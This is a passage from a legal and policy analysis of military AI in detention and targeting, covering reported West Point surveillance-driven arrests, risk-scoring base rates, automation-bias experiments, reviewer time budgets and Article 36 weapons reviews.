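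Human rights law may fill some of the gap. *Algorithmic Detention and International Human Rights Law* (2021) notes that the UN Human Rights Committee considers that states may not suspend the ban on arbitrary detention even in an emergency. It also raises the question of whether an algorithm alone could count as the "officer" who must consider whether a detention is valid. The human rights lawyer McGregor (2019) argues that detention decisions without any human decision-maker would violate human rights law.

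### Reported arrests in the West Bank

The most detailed account of AI influencing detention comes from a joint investigation by the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call. *Israeli military creating ChatGPT-like tool using vast collection of Palestinian surveillance data* (Davies and Abraham, 2025) describes a language model that Israel's Unit 8200 designed to analyse intercepted communications. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* cites a source who said the unit had trained it on 100 billion words of Arabic. Officers would be able to ask it questions about particular people.

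Three Israeli security sources confirmed that the large model existed, and an officer who said he led the project had described it in a public lecture. The unit was still training it in late 2024. The reporters could not establish whether anyone had put it into use, so their account does not link any arrest to it.

The sources said the army already used smaller language models to transcribe, translate and search intercepted conversations. These models helped it find Palestinians who expressed anger at the occupation or a wish to attack soldiers or settlers. The army had also used such models to predict who might throw stones at soldiers during raids. Commanders who knew no Arabic could read the translations and choose suspects from growing lists. The sources said this had made arrests much more frequent. One said the reason was sometimes simply "a division commander who wants 100 arrests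 per month".

The account gives no arrest figures from before and after the models came into use, and it identifies no detainee arrested because of one. Israel carried out mass arrests in the West Bank after October 2023, so a rise after that date would not by itself show that the software led to more arrests. The military declined to answer specific questions, but said that professionals used its tools in a rigorous process meant to make intelligence as accurate as possible.

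Several sources said that a vague suspicion was often enough to place someone in administrative detention. Israel can order this detention for six months at a time, without charge or trial, on undisclosed evidence. *Legality and Limits of Security Detention in IHL* (2021) explains that administrative detention is another name for internment. Israel disputes that the Fourth Geneva Convention formally applies in the West Bank, but the International Court of Justice and most states consider that it does.

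If the sources are right, this practice is very hard to reconcile with Article 78. A monthly number of arrests is not a security reason for interning any particular person, and anger at an occupying army is not in itself a threat. More accurate translation would not solve this. The sources considered the number of arrests a more pressing problem than the models' accuracy, because the software let the army find something incriminating about far more people.

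### What a score leaves out

A military could build a model that estimates how likely each detainee is to pose a threat, based on intelligence reports and the person's past activity, associates and social media posts. Deeks expects militaries to find such a tool useful when they decide whether to keep someone after a short initial detention and when they review a long one.

An official who interns someone under Article 78 has to identify the threat the person poses, the evidence for it, and why a milder measure would not prevent it. A score of 80 out of 100 only measures how closely the person resembles people whom the developers counted as threats, so it provides none of this information. McGregor points out that such outputs are correlations across a group, while both IHL and human rights law require an individual decision.

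Deeks answered this objection in a 2019 post on the ICRC's blog. A judge had told her that he considered only the person in front of him, and she replied that judges surely draw on their memories of similar defendants. She argued that a military might reasonably want to use an algorithm if tests show that it predicts behaviour more reliably, and that it may recommend releasing someone. Officers could still consider factors it leaves out, such as remorse.

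Every prediction about what someone will do relies on what other people have done. A board that interns a man because soldiers found detonators in his workshop assumes that people who hide detonators tend to use them. But the board applies that assumption to something he did, whereas a program's score may depend mainly on where he lives and who his relatives are. Deeks gives an example from policing of a pastor who befriends young men with arrest records in order to help them. A program that scores people by their associates might mark him as a serious threat.

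A board could use a score to decide which files need a closer look. The reason for internment would still have to come from the facts in the file.

### An example with 2,000 detainees

In a hypothetical example, a military holds 2,000 civilians, 100 of whom would carry out an attack if released. A tool flags 80 of those 100 and wrongly flags 190 of the other 1,900.

| | Would attack if freed | Would not attack | Total |
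|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 190 | 270 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 1,710 | 1,730 |
| Total | 100 | 1,900 | 2,000 |

If the military continues to hold everyone the tool flags, 190 of those 270 people, or 70 per cent, would not have attacked anyone. The cause is the low base rate, as it is with a target list. The tool wrongly flags only 10 per cent of harmless detainees, but harmless detainees outnumber attackers by 19 to 1.

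The tool still provides some information. A flagged detainee has a 30 per cent chance of being an attacker, compared with about 1 per cent for an unflagged one. If the military would otherwise have held all 2,000, following the tool would free 1,710 harmless people. However, the Fourth Convention requires a state to justify each internment, so it cannot hold everyone and then ask who can safely leave. A 30 per cent chance with no further evidence is a weak basis for calling an internment "absolutely necessary".

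In her Lieber Institute post, Pejic argues that a model should recommend detention only when its confidence is very high. This would reduce the number of harmless people held but free more of those who would attack. Each military would have to decide how many mistakes of each kind it could accept.

The detaining authority could not learn both error rates from experience. If it freed the 1,730 people whom the tool did not flag, it might find out about the 20 who went on to attack. It would never find out which of the 270 people still detained would have lived peacefully, because nobody can observe what a detainee would have done if released. Its records would show up to 20 mistaken releases but none of the 190 mistaken detentions. Officials who looked only at those records would probably set the tool to flag more people.

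Reviewers face similar pressure. McGregor warns that they may be afraid to release someone against the tool's advice in case an attack follows. She has also heard the opposite argument, that military officers are used to risk and would defer to an algorithm less than a civilian judge would. She recommends monitoring whether officers defer to the tool.

### Tools borrowed from criminal courts

The example may also overstate the tool's accuracy. Some US courts use risk assessments when deciding on bail, sentences or parole, and a military might want to adapt them. Deeks (2018) describes a study in which researchers trained an algorithm on data about more than 500,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. The algorithm was better than the judges had been at predicting who would offend while on bail.

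In her 2019 post, Deeks warned that militaries could fall into a "portability trap" if they borrowed the tools courts use. The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian and his co-authors use this term for failing to see that an algorithm designed for one social setting may mislead or do harm in another. Court tools use fairly objective data such as age, employment and past convictions, and the government must produce significant evidence to secure a conviction. Militaries often have only intelligence reports about a foreign society. They would also need past examples of people labelled as threats or non-threats, and they seldom test those labels as carefully as a court tests a criminal charge.

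Bridgeman doubts that a military could build a usable model during a conflict. People are unlikely to give reliable information to an enemy army, and signs of danger may become meaningless within months if alliances shift. To train the model, the military would already have to hold many people and know which of them it had been right to detain. She asks whether the result would be more accurate, cheaper or faster than existing boards.

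The data would improve as a conflict went on. Between 2003 and 2009 US forces in Iraq held and released tens of thousands of people. Deeks thinks an algorithm might have helped them decide whom to hold if they had recorded accurate information about each detainee and about what those they released did next. She also expects detention algorithms to work better for Israel, which probably has extensive information about most of the people it captures. The algorithms may be more accurate there, but the reports from the West Bank suggest that a military with that much data can also find a reason to detain almost anyone.

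### The double black box

Terry Hackett and Alexis Comninos, who work on detention at the ICRC, warn on its blog that AI may create a "double black-box effect" for internees. The authorities may be unable to fully understand how the software reached its recommendation, and they may also withhold some of the evidence from the internee to protect military secrets. Deeks earlier used "double black box" for a related problem, in which the public and other overseers face military operations that are hard to scrutinise and algorithms that are hard to explain.

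Hackett and Comninos cite Pejic's view that detainees must be told the reasons for their internment in enough detail to take immediate steps to challenge it. Suppose a military interns a woman who runs a shop. If it tells her that her phone called a bomb-maker on two dates in May, she can reply that customers use the phone and name the people who were there. If it tells her only that an assessment found her to be a threat, she has nothing specific to deny. Hackett and Comninos add that not knowing the reasons itself causes acute stress.

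Secret evidence was a problem for internees long before AI, but a board member with the right clearance can read a secret informant's report and judge whether it is credible. When the evidence is an opaque score, even someone who sees every document may be unable to say why the score is high. A supplier may also refuse to disclose how its software works. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists trade secrets and classification among the causes of opacity. That briefing concerns the use of force, but both causes could affect detention too.

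Hackett and Comninos conclude that a tool is unlikely to comply with IHL if it cannot give internees meaningful information about why they are detained. A military could avoid part of the problem by giving the board the facts behind a score but not the score itself. The board could then examine each fact and disclose those that are not secret. This would not help if all the important facts were secret, and the software would still have influenced which facts the board saw.

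### Faster and more consistent reviews

The best argument for using AI in detention is that existing reviews can be slow and uneven. Reviewing 2,000 internees twice a year requires 4,000 decisions. One board sitting eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would have to decide 16 cases a day, with 30 minutes to read each file, hear the detainee through an interpreter and reach a decision.

Software could gather and translate the documents for a detention review, warn staff about overdue reviews and show what has changed since the last review. For example, it might find that an informant who accused three detainees has since withdrawn the claim. It could also find cases with similar facts in which two boards reached opposite results, so that someone could re-examine both. None of these uses requires predicting what anyone will do. They would make reviews fairer only if the boards spent the saved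 time on the detainees, and a military might cut the number of boards instead.

Supporters also argue that software could be more impartial than people, who may be tired, frightened or prejudiced. Hackett and Comninos reply that a model trained on biased data can repeat and even amplify the bias. If soldiers detained men from one district on weaker evidence than others, a model trained on those decisions may consistently but unfairly rate men from that district as more dangerous. Human boards can be biased too, so a military would have to compare their decisions with the model's. The bail study makes such a comparison, but there is no public equivalent for wartime internment.

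"Shadow testing" is a way to begin evaluating a detention tool without putting detainees at risk. Developers run the tool on real cases as they happen, but the boards deciding those cases don't see its output. Experts then compare the tool's recommendations with the boards' decisions. Hackett and Comninos recommend this in addition to military exercises, which cannot reproduce everything that happens in a war. A shadow test could show, for example, that the tool recommends internment twice as often as the boards do for people from one ethnic group.

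When the tool and a board disagree, a shadow test does not show which was right. If the board releases the person, later events may give some indication, but if it continues the internment, there is no outcome to compare with the prediction. The test also cannot show how board members would behave if they saw the score.

### Health, family contact and life in the camp

Detention law also covers detainees' daily lives. Diakonia's *Detention and IHL* notes that Articles 79 to 135 of the Fourth Convention set out in detail how a state must treat interned civilians, and the Third Convention does the same for prisoners of war. The basic requirement in every conflict is to treat detainees humanely. Pejic doubts that developers could train an algorithm to apply this standard, because it is deliberately vague and depends on the circumstances.

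A camp could use software to control movement between buildings, which might let it use fewer guards and send the others to combat units. But Article 21 generally prohibits captors from keeping prisoners of war in close confinement, and Hackett and Comninos point out that these prisoners should be able to move widely within the camp. A system designed for a high-security prison might keep every door locked until a guard opened it. Hackett and Comninos describe this as a second portability trap, a legal one, in which a tool that is lawful in one kind of detention is unlawful in another.

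Fewer guards would also mean less human contact. The ICRC says that detaining authorities must keep direct contact with detainees because it builds trust, helps staff notice problems early and lets them keep order without force. For example, a guard who talks to a detainee every morning may notice that he has stopped eating, which a camera that tracks movement might miss.

Both Conventions require medical inspections at least once a month. Software could schedule these and detect that several people in one building have developed the same cough. Letting it sort requests for a doctor would be riskier, because a badly translated complaint of chest pain might end up at the bottom of the list. Hackett and Comninos insist that no algorithm may filter out a request for medical help or for contact with relatives.

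AI could do more good by helping detainees' families. Captors have to send information about the people they hold to a national bureau and to the ICRC's Central Tracing Agency, so that relatives can learn where the detainees are. Pejic notes that biometric registration could make this reporting faster and more accurate. Translation software could also speed up the delivery of letters that military censors read first. But if the camp fed those letters into a risk model, an internee who complained to his wife about the guards might receive a higher risk score. A military could prevent this by keeping family letters out of the data it uses to assess threats.

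### Release

Prisoners of war are sent home after active hostilities end, but interned civilians should be released as soon as the reasons for holding them no longer apply, even if the war continues. Those reasons can disappear between scheduled reviews. If a man is detained because he guided fighters through a mountain pass, and the army has since taken control of the pass, software could alert the review board before the next review.

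Deeks asks whether a military should release people with low threat scores by default, unless an official makes a compelling case against release. In the example of 2,000 detainees, this would free 1,730 people, of whom 20 would carry out an attack. The policy would use the tool where its predictions are most reliable, and the board could decide the other 270 cases without seeing a score. Commanders might find 20 attacks hard to accept, but the alternative is to keep all 1,730 people detained when about 1 per cent of them would carry out an attack.

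Detention can also change the behaviour that a model is meant to predict. According to news reports that Deeks cites, many people who later joined the Islamic State had spent time in US detention in Iraq, and some became radicalised there. A model trained on such cases might treat a long detention as a sign that someone is dangerous and recommend detaining them even longer.

A person's fingerprints and watchlist entry may remain in the military's database after release. Unless staff correct the entry, soldiers at the next checkpoint may detain the person again for a reason that a board has already rejected.

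## What human judgement requires, and how well people exercise it

An officer approving a strike and a board reviewing an internment both need to know how much of the decision they may leave to software. No IHL treaty expressly says that a human must decide. The ICRC accepts that machines may do technical tasks, but holds that people must make legal determinations because the rules bind them and not their software.

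The opposing argument is that decisions should be judged by their results. The legal test is whether an attacker's conclusion was reasonable on the information available, and the law mostly leaves open how the attacker reached it. Commanders already rely on radar, ballistic tables and analysts they have never met. If a program identifies rocket launchers more accurately than the staff do in tests, relying on it seems reasonable, and a commander who overrules it on instinct may kill people who would have lived if the commander had followed it. Even so, Blanchard and Bruun report a widely held view that people must be able to foresee and control the effects of the weapons they use.

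Woodcock and Dorsey object to comparing the software's error rate with people's, since people and software produce the result together. A program that makes fewer errors than analysts in a test may still lead to worse strikes if the analysts stop checking for themselves.

### Counting vehicles, classifying a building, ordering internment

Suppose a commander uses software to count the vehicles parked in a compound. The count has one right answer, so testers can count the vehicles themselves and measure how often the software is correct. Neither view requires a person to recount them every time, but the user does need to know when the count is likely to be wrong, for example when there is snow or the vehicles are under camouflage nets. Someone also has to interpret the number, because fourteen vehicles could belong to a supply unit or to wedding guests.

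Deciding that the compound is a military objective requires both a factual finding and an evaluation. Whether it holds ammunition is a question of fact. Soldiers can sometimes check the answer after capturing the place, so developers can measure how often a model predicts it correctly. Whether destroying the ammunition now would bring a definite military advantage depends on the commander's plan, and there is no agreed answer to compare a model's output with. The argument from reliability therefore supports using software for the factual question but not for the evaluation.

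Accepting a classification from software differs from accepting an analyst's opinion, although supporters of reliance on software can reply that the commander forms neither independently. The analyst is bound by the same law as the commander, who can ask how the analyst reached the opinion and what would change it. If the classification comes from software, the commander has nobody to ask unless someone on the staff has also made the judgement.

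An internment order takes away a person's liberty as well as stating a fact about them. Even if software could predict perfectly who would attack, officials would still have to decide whether a milder measure would be enough, or whether to intern a 75-year-old man with a failing heart. The ICRC says human authorities must consider age, health and other individual circumstances.

The two views hardly differ over the count, but the ICRC's is more convincing for the building and the internment. Both views depend on how people behave, because relying on a tool reasonably requires noticing when conditions have made it unreliable, and making a legal determination requires more than repeating the tool's output. Researchers have tested how people respond to advice from machines, though mostly outside the military.

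### When people follow bad advice

Some of the most worrying results come from *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). The researchers had participants fly simulated drone missions and reminded them that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images of places, each shown for 650 milliseconds and marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants decided from memory which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, decided again, and chose whether to fire a missile. The robot had told participants it could make mistakes, and its opinions were in fact random.

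In a laboratory experiment with 135 people, participants changed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases where a robot disagreed with them. In an online experiment with 423 people, they did so in 67.3 per cent of such cases. Their first answers had been right 72.1 per cent of the time in the laboratory and 65.0 per cent online. After the robot disagreed, accuracy fell to 53.8 per cent in the laboratory and 41.3 per cent online. The robot's human appearance made little difference, since participants also changed their identification in 65.1 per cent of disagreements with a plain machine with a text box.

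Holbrook and colleagues did not specifically recruit soldiers or try to imitate real target identification. Participants could not look at the symbol again before making their final decision. On average they were only about 55 per cent confident in their first answers, and in the online experiment they rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Deferring to the robot would have been sensible if it were the better judge, but they had no evidence that it was. The task is a reasonable model of the decision facing an officer who sees only a label and a score, but a poor model for an analyst who can consult the whole file.

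Even people who can see the evidence may follow bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced readers fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent, and that of very experienced readers from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. The researchers invented the suggestions, so the study does not measure how often a real product gives wrong advice.

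*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) used a task closer to military work and a much larger sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to classify an aircraft as friendly or enemy from its visible features. In most rounds they then received a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI and could change their answer, which they did 23 per cent of the time.

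How much people relied on the AI depended on their general knowledge and experience of AI. The estimated rate of switching was 20 per cent for people with the least, peaked at 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. People also switched more often in harder rounds, and less often if they had done well when practising.

The suggestions were right about as often as they were wrong, so switching was not always a mistake. These rates therefore measure how often people relied on AI, not how often it misled them. Only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

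### Results from military participants

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) gave the same aircraft test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared their results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. The comparison used the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, and the survey group did so in 9.0 per cent. In trials where the AI was wrong, the rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent after adjusting for differences between the groups.

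The cadets also took account of how well tested their adviser was. They switched 8.5 per cent of the time when told it had been extensively tested and 4.6 per cent when told it was still in testing. The public hardly distinguished between the two.

West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, and Kahn and colleagues think this may explain the result, but they cannot prove it. The cadets had more experience with AI than the public and took the test three years later, in 2025. They were also better at identifying aircraft in practice, although the adjusted rates allow for that.

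The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would make distrust far more common than overtrust. This figure is doubtful because it seems to include many trials in which a cadet was right, the AI agreed, and the cadet kept the answer. Kahn and colleagues write that they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, and they counted 516. But the 236 cadets each had five easy rounds, with AI advice in about four-ninths of them, which gives only about 524 trials with advice in total. Advice that is right half the time would contradict people in only about half of those.

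Better evidence of distrust comes from two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, which Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross conducted for *Black Box Warfare* (2026) using a close replica of a real targeting system. The abstract, reproduced in security expert Bruce Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it deserves trust. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky explains that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, especially if many civilians might die. Giving participants more detailed information removed the difference. The researchers found no automation bias.

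This is by far the largest of these experiments with military participants, but it compares two sources of information and, as Shereshevsky describes it, does not measure how often participants noticed that a target was false. A person may trust software less than a colleague and still approve most of the software's mistakes. Participants also knew that nobody would die, and they may have been more careful because researchers were watching. A reader of Schneier's blog raised this last point and contrasted the result with the 20-second reviews reported in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong.

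An officer can distrust software and still approve its targets in seconds if the procedure requires it. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that if standing orders require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the organisation rather than the individual's bias.

People may also trust a machine's facts but not its values. In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a field study of ethical decisions in military scenarios, participants often questioned whether a robot adviser understood morality. One found it "useful for intel" but did not particularly trust its advice. None wrote that they followed it blindly. Trusting a machine only for facts is close to the ICRC's distinction between information and legal determination, but it does not protect against false information. The study also relied on participants' own explanations, which may not match what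 they would do under pressure.

Trusting a system too little can be as deadly as trusting it too much. In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

What participants could check may help explain why these results differ. Holbrook's participants were unsure and had no evidence to consult, and they usually gave way. The cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide and seldom followed bad advice. The radiologists could check too, but they had come to trust the tool after ten correct suggestions in a row. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when a tool was consistently accurate than when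 its accuracy varied.

That finding weakens the argument that a reliable tool needs less checking. Suppose 1 per cent of the targets on a list are false and each reviewer checks 50 targets in a shift. About 60 per cent of reviewers will see no false targets in that shift. They will have been right to agree with the software every time, which prepares them poorly to notice when it is wrong.

### What a reviewer needs

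A reviewer first needs information that did not come from the tool, including information about what the tool left out. War on the Rocks (2026) distinguishes ordinary automation bias from a "triage trap". In ordinary automation bias, a commander sees several plausible targets but gives too much weight to the recommended one. In a triage trap, AI-enabled workflows narrow the options before the commander knows there was a choice. A reviewer who sees only the top ten targets cannot ask why the eleventh ranked lower, or whether the software ignored a report that a building was a clinic.

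Reviewers also need to know where the tool tends to fail. The Cove, an Australian Army forum, describes commanders who must answer for AI recommendations that they "neither built nor reviewed, and cannot fully audit", with ninety seconds to decide. Commanders could not audit a neural network even with much more time, but someone can tell them how often it has been wrong in similar terrain and how old its data are. The cadets adjusted their trust after reading a single sentence about testing. The ICRC wants screens to show how current the underlying data are and how much weight the software gives those data.

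A reviewer who finds a mistake can do nothing about it without the authority to refuse. Assaad and Dorsey stress that people must keep the power to question and override recommendations when time is short. The experiments gave participants this freedom, so they are weak evidence of how a lieutenant would review a target list that their colonel has already praised.

Finally, the military must not punish reviewers for taking time. Commanders notice a delay at once but may never learn of a wrong approval. If a headquarters judges its staff by the number of targets they approve per shift, it will rate its most careful analyst lowest. War on the Rocks argues that doctrine, command climate and evaluation criteria determine whether officers treat judgement as a duty or as friction. Woodcock and Dorsey consider friction useful because it gives people room to doubt and verify.

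All of this depends on having enough time, and time is the easiest of the conditions to calculate in advance.

### The time budget

Suppose a headquarters assigns 20 people, the size of the US Army's Maven team, to review targets, and they do nothing else for 12 hours. Together they have 20 × 12 × 60 = 14,400 minutes, so:

minutes per target = 14,400 ÷ number of targets

| Targets in the shift | Time for each, one reviewer per target | Time for each reviewer, two per target | Staff needed for one 30-minute review of each |
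|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 144 minutes | 72 minutes | 5 |
| 1,000 | 14.4 minutes | 7.2 minutes | 42 |
| 10,000 | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds | 417 |

In 14.4 minutes, a reviewer might spend five minutes comparing old and recent images, five reading the reports behind the label, and three looking for signs of civilians nearby. That leaves about a minute and a half to write down the reasons, and no time to request a new image or call the analyst who wrote a report. If meals, handovers and software faults take up a quarter of the shift, the time falls to 10.8 minutes. With 10,000 targets, the reviewer can read the label and perhaps look at one picture.

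At the reported early pace of the Iran war, about 1,250 targets a day, two 12-hour shifts of 20 reviewers could have spent 23 minutes on each target, so the pace did not by itself rule out a serious check. Woodcock and Dorsey also report a Pentagon ambition to generate up to 1,000 targets an hour. At that rate, 20 reviewers would have 1.2 minutes for each target, and a 15-minute review of each would require 250 reviewers working at the same time.

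An average review time can mislead because some targets need less attention than others. A radar on an empty hilltop is easier to verify than a house. If reviewers spent five minutes on each of 800 simple targets, they would have 52 minutes for each of the other 200. This is a sensible use of time if the targets are sorted correctly. A system that sorted targets by their existing labels might have assigned the school in Minab to the five-minute check.

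Reviewers also get tired. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (2025), a study of undersea threat detection, found that fatigue made people more confident in their false alarms. Software that pointed out possible targets did not improve performance when people were alert, but performance with it did not decline as they grew tired. A tired reviewer using such software may therefore be no worse at spotting targets, but less likely to doubt a false alarm.

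### Training and better displays

The West Point results suggest that training may help, but the two groups compared differed in several ways. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) reports an experiment that isolated the effect of a warning. Participants classified tissue samples with an AI that gave incorrect recommendations on one type of sample, then continued without it. Warning participants about AI errors made them less likely to adopt the AI's bias.

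A little general education about AI may not be enough. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people with moderate knowledge of AI relied on it more than people with almost none. Horowitz and Kahn did not train anyone, so their survey cannot show that a short course would have this effect, but it is a reason to teach staff how their own system fails rather than about AI in general. Even the most experienced radiologists were wrong in more than half of the cases with bad advice, which also limits what to expect from training. Training should therefore include practice with wrong outputs, especially after a long run of correct ones.

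Showing uncertainty can help people adjust their trust, as it did for the cadets, but it is less clear that explanations help them find mistakes. In the Israeli experiments, more detail made participants as willing to approve strikes based on software as those based on human intelligence. That is an improvement if the software is right, but an explanation that repeats a false record may only make the false target more convincing. Kahn and colleagues note that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI.

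The most useful details are those a reviewer can check. An officer has little to investigate if the system reports "Military building, 92 per cent", but if it reports "Military building, according to a record from 2013; no image examined since", the officer knows to look for a more recent image.

### Judging before seeing the answer

Some experimental evidence supports having reviewers reach their own conclusion before they see the recommendation. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, a set of face-matching experiments, found that performance fell steeply when the AI was wrong, and cites preliminary evidence from other studies that deciding first reduces over-reliance. Holbrook and colleagues also suggest a period of deliberation before the advice appears, or showing it only on request. They cite a study in which such measures reduced overtrust, though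 the participants were planning healthy meals.

In Holbrook's own experiments, participants answered first but still abandoned their answer in most disagreements with the AI. The cadets also answered first, and they usually kept a correct answer when the AI was wrong. They could recheck the aircraft and the guide, whereas Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory. Answering first seems to protect people mainly when they can return to the evidence behind their answer.

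A military using this method should therefore make reviewers record their reasons along with each yes or no, and keep the sources available to them when the software's answer appears. If a reviewer then changes a "no" to a "yes", the record should show what new fact justified the change. This takes longer than reading a recommendation and agreeing, so it is much more practical for a list of 1,000 targets than for one of 10,000.

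### A second reviewer or a shorter list

A second reviewer is a familiar safeguard, but none of these experiments tested one on AI-generated targets. Its value depends on whether the reviewers judge independently and how much time they have. Suppose 50 of 1,000 targets are false and one reviewer misses 40 per cent of them, so 20 get through. If a second reviewer with the same miss rate separately checks every target, either reviewer can block a target, and their mistakes are independent, only 8 get through.

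With the same staff, however, each reviewer has 7.2 minutes instead of 14.4. If the hurry makes each miss 65 per cent of the false targets, 21 get through, slightly more than with one careful reviewer. The second reviewer is also less useful if they can see that the first has approved the target. Holbrook's participants showed how strongly another opinion can influence someone who is unsure.

Limiting the number of targets avoids this trade-off. If a proper review takes 30 minutes, 20 people can complete 480 reviews in a shift, and the headquarters should approve no more targets than that. The ICRC recommends "tactical patience", which means deliberately slowing parts of the process to leave time for careful consideration.

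Shereshevsky gives another reason for limits. Armed forces used to leave many lawful targets alone, partly because they could not find or strike them all. Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany argue that software removes this restraint, so it could lead to far more destruction even if every strike were lawful. They suggest, among other responses, allowing AI-assisted strikes that would harm civilians only when the target is of high value. Shereshevsky acknowledges that "high value" is hard to define and that the defender might react by placing more of its forces among civilians.

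Delay lets some fighters escape or attack, so commanders would need an exception for urgent threats, such as a launcher preparing to fire. They would also need a way to stop the exception from covering every target on the list. They could put the most important of the remaining targets first and let the others wait.

A military can measure how long its reviewers need by running an exercise with planted false targets. It can vary the time available and count how many false targets the reviewers catch and how many lawful targets they wrongly reject. If they catch 90 per cent of the false targets in 15 minutes but only 30 per cent in 90 seconds, the commander will know that more false targets would get through if a longer list left less time to review each one.

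## Legal review, testing and the new rules proposed

A military can run such exercises before it uses a tool on real people, as part of the legal review required by Article 36 of Additional Protocol I. Under that article, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The review assesses the tool in general, under the conditions in which the military expects to use it. The commander must still judge whether each attack is lawful.

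States can easily neglect this duty because the Protocol prescribes no procedure, no outside body checks the reviews, and states need not publish them. Only a minority of the Protocol's more than 170 parties have publicly described a standing review procedure. The United States is not a party, but Pentagon policy has required legal reviews of its weapons since 1974.

### Whether the duty covers support software

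Software that ranks buildings is harder to classify than a missile, because Article 36 does not define its terms. Lawyers usually take "means of warfare" to cover weapons and the equipment that makes them work, and "method of warfare" to cover how a force uses them.

On the narrow reading, a state has to review only things that injure people or damage property, and the parts that control those things. US Army regulations, for example, define a weapon by whether it is intended to have those effects. A program that steers a loitering munition would need a review because it is part of the weapon, but one that shows analysts a ranked list would not, because nothing happens to anyone on the list until a person orders an attack. One practical argument for this reading is that maps, radios and weather forecasts all influence attacks, and a legal office that had to review them all would have less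 time for weapons.

The ICRC reads the duty more widely, holding that states must review a support system that forms part of a weapon system, or part of the process in which they expect to use one. That would cover Maven when staff use it to nominate targets or match weapons to them. For all other support systems involved in decisions to use force, detain or intern, the ICRC recommends that states consider a review, at least as good practice. This weaker recommendation covers a tool that scores internees. For it, the ICRC cites the duty in Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions to respect and ensure respect for the Conventions, rather than Article 36.

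The wide reading is more convincing for targeting. A force that replaces hand-built target files with software producing hundreds of entries a day has changed how it chooses what to attack, which is a change of method in the ordinary sense of the word. A test of whether the software's output could change who or what the force attacks would answer the objection about maps and radios. Under that test, a behaviour score that adds names to a list would need review, but a weather forecast that only delays a strike would not. States have not agreed on such a test, and a government that prefers the narrow reading can skip the review without breaking a settled rule.

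### What a review should examine

The ICRC wants reviewers to consider the software's technical features, the habits of the people who use it, and the difficulties of using it in war.

Reviewers examining the software of a tool that scores people by their phone records would ask who counted as a fighter in the training data, how often the tool wrongly flags civilians, and how old its records are. A lawyer who read Lavender's training labels might have noticed the civil defence workers whom its developers reportedly labelled as Hamas operatives. Reviewers examining the users would ask how long an analyst will spend on each name and whether anyone ever rejects one. The conditions of use include the region, the enemy, the sensors available and the share of the population who are fighters.

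A tool could be lawful to use with a half-hour check of each name but unlawful with a 20-second check, and a review limited to the code could approve it without accounting for the difference. Approval should therefore come with conditions. Reviewers might allow an image-recognition tool to nominate vehicles in open country but not in towns, or allow a scoring tool to suggest files for investigation but not to suggest targets. The ICRC recommends that armed forces use these systems only for tasks and settings in which they have rigorously tested and reviewed them. It also wants developers to record the limits of their tests for users, including whether they tested the system only in simulations.

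### When an update needs a new review

Software may change every week after its legal review, whereas a rifle stays much the same. Under the ICRC's rule, a state must update the review whenever it uses the system in a new way or modifies it in a way that changes its function or effects.

The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, a bill that Senator Adam Schiff introduced in the U.S. Senate in June, would require a new review of a system after a material change in its algorithms, its missions, its targets, the environments where forces will use it, or the countermeasures they expect from the enemy. A model trained in Afghanistan would need another review before forces used it in the Philippines, even if nobody had changed its code.

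By either standard, Maven would have needed several reviews. It went from labelling video to nominating targets, then gained language models and, after Minab, functions that reassess old intelligence. Lowering the threshold on a scoring tool should also require a review because it changes who is on the list, even though an officer can do it in seconds without a developer.

A full legal review of every update would be impractical, especially for commercial language models that suppliers replace several times a year. A military could instead keep a fixed set of test cases, including schools, clinics and outdated records, and run each new version through it. If the new version made more mistakes than the old one on civilian sites, or behaved differently on some class of target, the update would go back to the lawyers. The test set would have to stay secret from the developers, who might tune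 the model to pass it.

### Testing with civilians present

Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a program meets its specification. Human Rights Watch points out that such methods are hard to apply to AI, especially to systems whose outputs are probabilities. And nobody can completely specify what a military objective looks like. Testers have to rely on simulations and trials, which reveal only part of how a system will behave. Human Rights Watch argues that militaries are adopting AI faster than they can test it, and that they are now testing it on the battlefield.

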